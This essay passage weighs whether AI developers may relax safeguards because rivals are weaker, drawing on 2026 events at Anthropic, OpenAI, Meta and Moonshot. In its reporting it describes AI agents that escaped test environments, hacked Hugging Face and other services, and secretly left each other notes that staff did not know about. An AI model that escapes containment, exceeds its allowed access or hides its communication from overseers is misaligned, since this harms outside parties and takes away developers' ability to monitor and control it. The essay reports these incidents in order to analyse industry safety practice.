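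The way Anthropic made the change counts in its favor. It announced the new policy and gave its reasons before it reached the capability levels at which the old requirements would have been hardest to meet. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, concludes that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. A developer that had privately decided never to pause alone, but left the promise to do so on its website, would be like the importer who signs a pledge against bribery and keeps paying bribes. It would be deceiving its employees, its customers and any rival that was holding back in response.

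But an open announcement helps people only with decisions they haven't made yet. An employee can now leave, and a customer can choose another supplier, but the engineer can't go back and take the job she turned down in 2024. According to Mowshowitz, Holden Karnofsky advocated the change and thinks the old strategy of specific commitments was a mistake, but he wasn't at Anthropic when it made them. That may affect how we judge Karnofsky, but it doesn't release the company from commitments it made in its own name.

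GovAI hopes other developers will copy Anthropic's new risk reports, but worries that some will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequately replacing them.

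## Do AI developers' reasons for matching rivals pass the tests?

A developer that relaxes a safeguard because a rival's is weaker must first show that the rival's actually is weaker. In the summer of 2026 this looked easy, because several leading companies had just reported security incidents involving their own models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. In early August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system after a testing company set up the test incorrectly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026).

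But Amodei (2026) admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar, less severe incidents happened at Anthropic too, so these incidents don't divide the industry into careful and careless companies. He argues that every developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own failure. OpenAI also seems to have adopted at least one safeguard early. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that a footnote in Amodei's second essay, from November, credits OpenAI with assessing the risks of internal training and deployment since the summer. Amodei now wants the law to require such assessments.

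A developer can hardly check how careful its rivals are. Forlini reports that OpenAI's agents spent months leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know about. If OpenAI's own staff missed this, Anthropic and Google had little chance of noticing. Published safety reports are only a partial check. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Brittney Ball (2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

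Independent evaluators could make it easier to compare developers' safeguards. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Evaluators with that access to both companies could judge which has the weaker safeguards. Until they do, a developer that matches a rival it believes has weaker safeguards is guessing, like the sales manager who assumes that every other bidder has paid. If the developer had good grounds but guessed wrong, it has at most an excuse.

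### What slowing down has cost

A delay can seriously damage a developer. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Willison (2026) quotes, explains that developers recover much of the enormous cost of training a model in the few months after its release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink. Every week of delay shortens the period when the model earns most. Developers also commit to buying computing power long before they know what they will earn. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in that quarter and about $895 billion in future spending commitments. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei as saying "you go bankrupt" if you buy computing power for growth that comes a year late.

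But Amodei was explaining why he bought less computing power than he might need, and he criticized rivals for spending without understanding the risk. A developer chooses how much spending to commit to. If it has left no room for a delay of a few weeks, it resembles a firm that borrows heavily to enter a corrupt market and then cites its debts as an excuse.

Anthropic seems to have some room to slow down. On November 30, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to make the model's behavior more reliable and its weights, the numbers that make up a model, harder to steal. Anthropic's revenue had grown by about 47 percent in the third quarter. On the pessimistic assumption that growth depends entirely on new models, the delay would push all later revenue back by six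 weeks. At the same growth rate, the company would earn about $21 billion in a quarter when it would otherwise have earned $25 billion. Losing $4 billion would hurt, but the company would still be growing, and it had just raised $81 billion on the stock market.

A developer that delays a model has more reason to worry about falling behind its rivals than about being ruined. Amodei called Anthropic's training delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a developer that waits six weeks now loses about as much progress as it would have lost by waiting twelve weeks a year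 earlier.

OpenAI's experience shows that a developer can lose some time and stay near the front. In August it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, but work on its products continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it watches. Experts told Fortune that investigating the Hugging Face attack had probably cost $4 million to $15 million in computing.

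In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying it did so "at a real competitive cost". Yet by November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on an index of benchmarks, though it scored 17 points lower when Epoch AI's staff graded the two models' work by hand (Epoch AI, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). OpenAI might have been further ahead without the pauses, but they plainly didn't ruin the company.

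Anthropic waited much longer when it was a far smaller company. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that it had delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. In an interview described in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he said the company had also feared starting an arms race in 2022. Someone else then released a chatbot first. Amodei thinks that the world "gained a few months" and that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI. That was a serious loss, but the company survived and went on to earn $17 billion in a quarter. Its survival doesn't prove that such a delay is safe for every developer, because we are less likely to hear from those that waited and failed.

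The evidence on how investors react to slowing down is mixed. Martin notes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI stocks fell in the week after several chief executives called for a slower pace in September. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its delay. Many things move a share price in one day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but it also doesn't support the claim that they punish every delay. OpenAI postponed its stock market listing until at least 2027 because Altman thought it could do its safety work better as a private company.

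The Chinese developer Moonshot gave up capability rather than time. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, though its predecessor had scored only 33 percent. Moonshot still had a strong product. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranks it first among models whose weights anyone can download and places it about three months behind the best public models of any kind. The best American model with downloadable weights was about six months behind.

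So a smaller follower can sometimes afford restraint too. But removing one dangerous skill usually costs less than withholding a whole model. A start-up with four months of cash and investors waiting for its next release could collapse if it delayed that release by three months. It may pass the ruin test, which the market leaders haven't come close to passing.

### Did anyone follow?

A developer may accept that it would survive a delay but still think the delay pointless. According to a report summarized by Fudan University, a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a joint pause, because that laboratory would fall behind while its competitors carried on. Martin compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

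This argument is plausible for the danger that comes from the race as a whole. If any of five companies could build a system that nobody can control, one company's caution doesn't remove the danger. The argument is much weaker for the harm a developer's own models do. When OpenAI cut its test environments off from the internet, it made another attack by its own agents less likely, whatever Meta or Google did. Similarly, the factory that stops dumping its waste in the river reduces the pollution even if other factories keep dumping theirs.

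Rivals were at least quick to express support. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published his first essay, which called for slower progress, at 10 a.m. on September 12. An hour later, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI division, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know they were only trying to capture their regulators.

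Companies changed their conduct more slowly. The posts from Musk and Hassabis didn't commit their companies to delaying anything. In the essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to only one step regardless of what its rivals did, admitting the evaluators. He announced a delay eleven weeks later. InfoQ reports that by then Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one new model and was holding back some others until it had better filters against misuse. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment.

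It is hard to tell whether any of these companies acted because another had. OpenAI's two pauses came after its own incidents, and its framework already required it to slow work on Astra, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains. Amodei said that Anthropic's delay was not a response to an incident, but he didn't present it as a response to OpenAI either. Within hours of his announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits for the industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, but the proposal didn't match Anthropic's six-week delay.

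This record undermines any confident claim that restraint can't spread, though it doesn't prove that it does. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt. Less than six weeks later, Moonshot released a model that it had deliberately made worse at hacking. A developer that assumes its rivals will never hold back should at least check their recent actions.

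### Would a less careful developer take the lead?

The replacement claim is the most serious argument for keeping pace with rivals. Amodei argues that Anthropic can do more good by building AI carefully than by leaving the work to others, and that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful systems first.

Roger Dearnaley put the argument in numbers in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. If a developer thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well if it moves quickly, but only 60 percent if anyone else in the race does, then stopping alone would be a bad bet.

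A delay can have a different result, however. Suppose six weeks of extra safety work would raise the careful developer's chance of a good outcome from 80 to 85 percent, but with a 10 percent risk that a rival overtakes it for good. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 82.5 percent, which is better than the 80 percent from carrying on. The delay becomes a mistake only if the risk of being overtaken for good is above 20 percent.

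Amodei's argument about China allows for some delay. In his September essay, he warned that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democratic countries slowed down by more than their lead. He puts that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, while Raschka's comparison of public models implies about three months. A six-week delay would use up just under half of a three-month lead. The argument therefore gives a developer a reason not to wait a year, but very little reason to skip a safeguard improvement that takes six weeks.

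The developer also has to show that its replacement would be worse. Moonshot's decision makes it harder to assume that Chinese developers don't care about misuse. But people who download Kimi K3.1 Pro can run it where Moonshot can't watch them, and they can try to train the missing material back in. A world that relied on such models might well be more dangerous than one that relied on Claude, but this judgment about probabilities falls well short of the proof beyond reasonable doubt that Green demands.

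American developers face the brewers' problem. Each can believe that it is the careful one, and at least one must be wrong. Amodei replies that Anthropic makes its rivals more careful, because good job candidates choose it for its responsible practices and other companies then copy those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and so induces others to race too. Amodei says in a footnote that Anthropic would still have a good influence on its rivals if it weren't in the lead, though a weaker one.

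### Would the company say so openly?

Developers readily announced their delays in 2026, but a delay is good publicity for a company that wants to seem careful. Disclosure matters more when a company relaxes a safeguard. OpenAI has promised to say publicly if it relaxes its requirements because of a rival, and Anthropic has promised to explain any decision that relies on comparisons with rivals when the danger from the whole industry is high. This promised openness is a real advantage over hiding a bribe by recording it as a consulting fee.

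Outsiders still can't easily verify what a company announces. One LessWrong commenter asked whether Anthropic might have finished training one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that somebody would expose such a deception. Both could be right, and it would be useful for the embedded evaluators to find out.

Even a candid company has to ask what its rule would encourage if every developer adopted it. If they all announced that they would relax their safeguards to just above the level of their least careful competitor, one careless company could lower the standard for the whole industry, and it would know in advance that its rivals would follow. A rule of matching the most careful competitor would instead let one company's improvement raise the standard for all of them. Both rules depend on what others do, but only the second would still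 look reasonable to the people it puts at risk.

### People who never agreed to the risk

Hugging Face wasn't competing with OpenAI to build frontier models, and it hadn't agreed to be a target. The damage was small, but Amodei wrote in September that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents, equally out of control, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nearly everyone harmed by that would be someone who doesn't work for an AI developer and has no say in how any developer tests its models.

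Developers can answer that delay harms outsiders as well. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, expects AI to cure many more. A patient who dies while a company runs extra tests hasn't agreed to the delay either. This is a serious reason to build AI quickly, but it would apply just as much if the developer had no rivals, so it doesn't support the claim that a safeguard becomes less necessary because a competitor has dropped it.

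A very small risk can still outweigh a large commercial loss. Suppose dropping a safeguard saves a developer six weeks but adds a one in 100,000 chance of a disaster that would kill a million people, which amounts to ten expected deaths. Green wouldn't let the formula companies trade children's lives for sales, so presumably he shouldn't let a developer trade these deaths for a few billion dollars. The developer can reply that the disaster would be just as likely whatever it did, but that is the replacement claim again, and the developer has to prove it.

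### Leaders, followers and the size of the danger

The two best arguments for matching a rival apply to different companies. A market leader can argue that somebody worse might take its place if it paused, but it is usually too rich to claim that pausing would ruin it. A small follower may really face ruin, but its pausing would not change which company leads.

The size of the danger matters just as much. Testing a shopping assistant for two weeks instead of four is a minor lapse that makes it recommend the wrong shoes more often. Releasing a model that can help people make biological weapons, with filters that its developer knows are too weak, is far more dangerous.

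| Developer | Minor lapse | Lapse that could contribute to a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Market leader | Neither a justification nor an excuse. It can afford the extra testing, and others are likely to copy it. | Neither, on present evidence. It would have a justification if it proved that a less careful rival would otherwise take over and do more harm, and perhaps an excuse if it had strong grounds to believe this but was wrong. |
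| Smaller follower | A justification, if the extra testing would ruin it, the harm is slight and it is open about what it does. An excuse, if it was reasonably mistaken about its rivals. | Neither. Its collapse would be less bad than the risk to others, and its restraint wouldn't put a worse company in the lead. |

The follower is permitted a minor lapse, much like the small importer at the port. This permission covers fewer cases than it seems to, because a company that says two more weeks of testing would destroy it should be able to support that claim with its accounts.

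Individual employees may deserve more leniency than their companies. An engineer might ship a weak filter because her manager tells her every other laboratory does the same, and she may have little way to check that claim. Chief executives can't use this excuse as easily after a year of publicly describing the danger.

### Asking for binding rules

The duty to work for common rules applies to AI developers too. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,171 signatures. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The signatories describe "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

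Critics answered that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). That criticism is too hasty, because a company can campaign against a practice while still taking part in it, as the importer could with bribes. But the statement is a weak form of working for reform, because the signatories ask for tools that would make a slowdown possible, not for a law that would require one. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed but added that he would like the companies to start designing such tools voluntarily.

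The text of a bill is better evidence of what a company wants. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under it, the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and involved either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates considered this weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. The draft set no licensing standards for the evaluators who would check the models, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

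Amodei asked for much more in November: mandatory testing, evaluators inside each company, and a ban on training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds unless their safeguards had improved to match. According to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, he wrote that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and leave states free to go further. Mowshowitz, often a critic of the company, strongly agreed with him on this. If Anthropic's lobbyists now press for a bill like that, the company will have done much of what its duty to work for reform requires. If they keep circulating something closer to the October draft, the essay should count for little toward that duty.

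Sacks suspects that Anthropic wants rules that would hurt smaller companies. He complains, according to InfoQ, that the company's model legislation covers any AI model trained with 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's and New York's laws. He also objects that it counts later training by other firms toward that total. A start-up that adapted a large public model might then have to pay for audits designed for Anthropic. Amodei had told critics in August that the company tries "very hard" to slow frontier developers while helping smaller ones (Fortune, 2026). Both men could test that claim by checking which companies would have to pay for audits. If the threshold covers firms that pose little danger, Anthropic should support raising it or exempting them, because it can't count a burden on small competitors as reform.

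OpenAI's November proposals are vaguer. Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each threshold. They suggest measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Constantin points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. Altman and Brockman argue that common rules would keep careful developers from being left behind, but rules that nobody checks or enforces wouldn't protect those developers.

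Anthropic's proposal on self-improvement is specific enough to compare with its conduct. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a trial period of 14 days. Amodei thinks even 14 days would prevent the fastest cycle of self-improvement, and says the company may lengthen the period. Favoring a stricter rule than it follows is not deceptive, since Anthropic has published both numbers. But if competition is the reason it stops at 14 days, it should be able to explain what it would lose by waiting at least 46 more.
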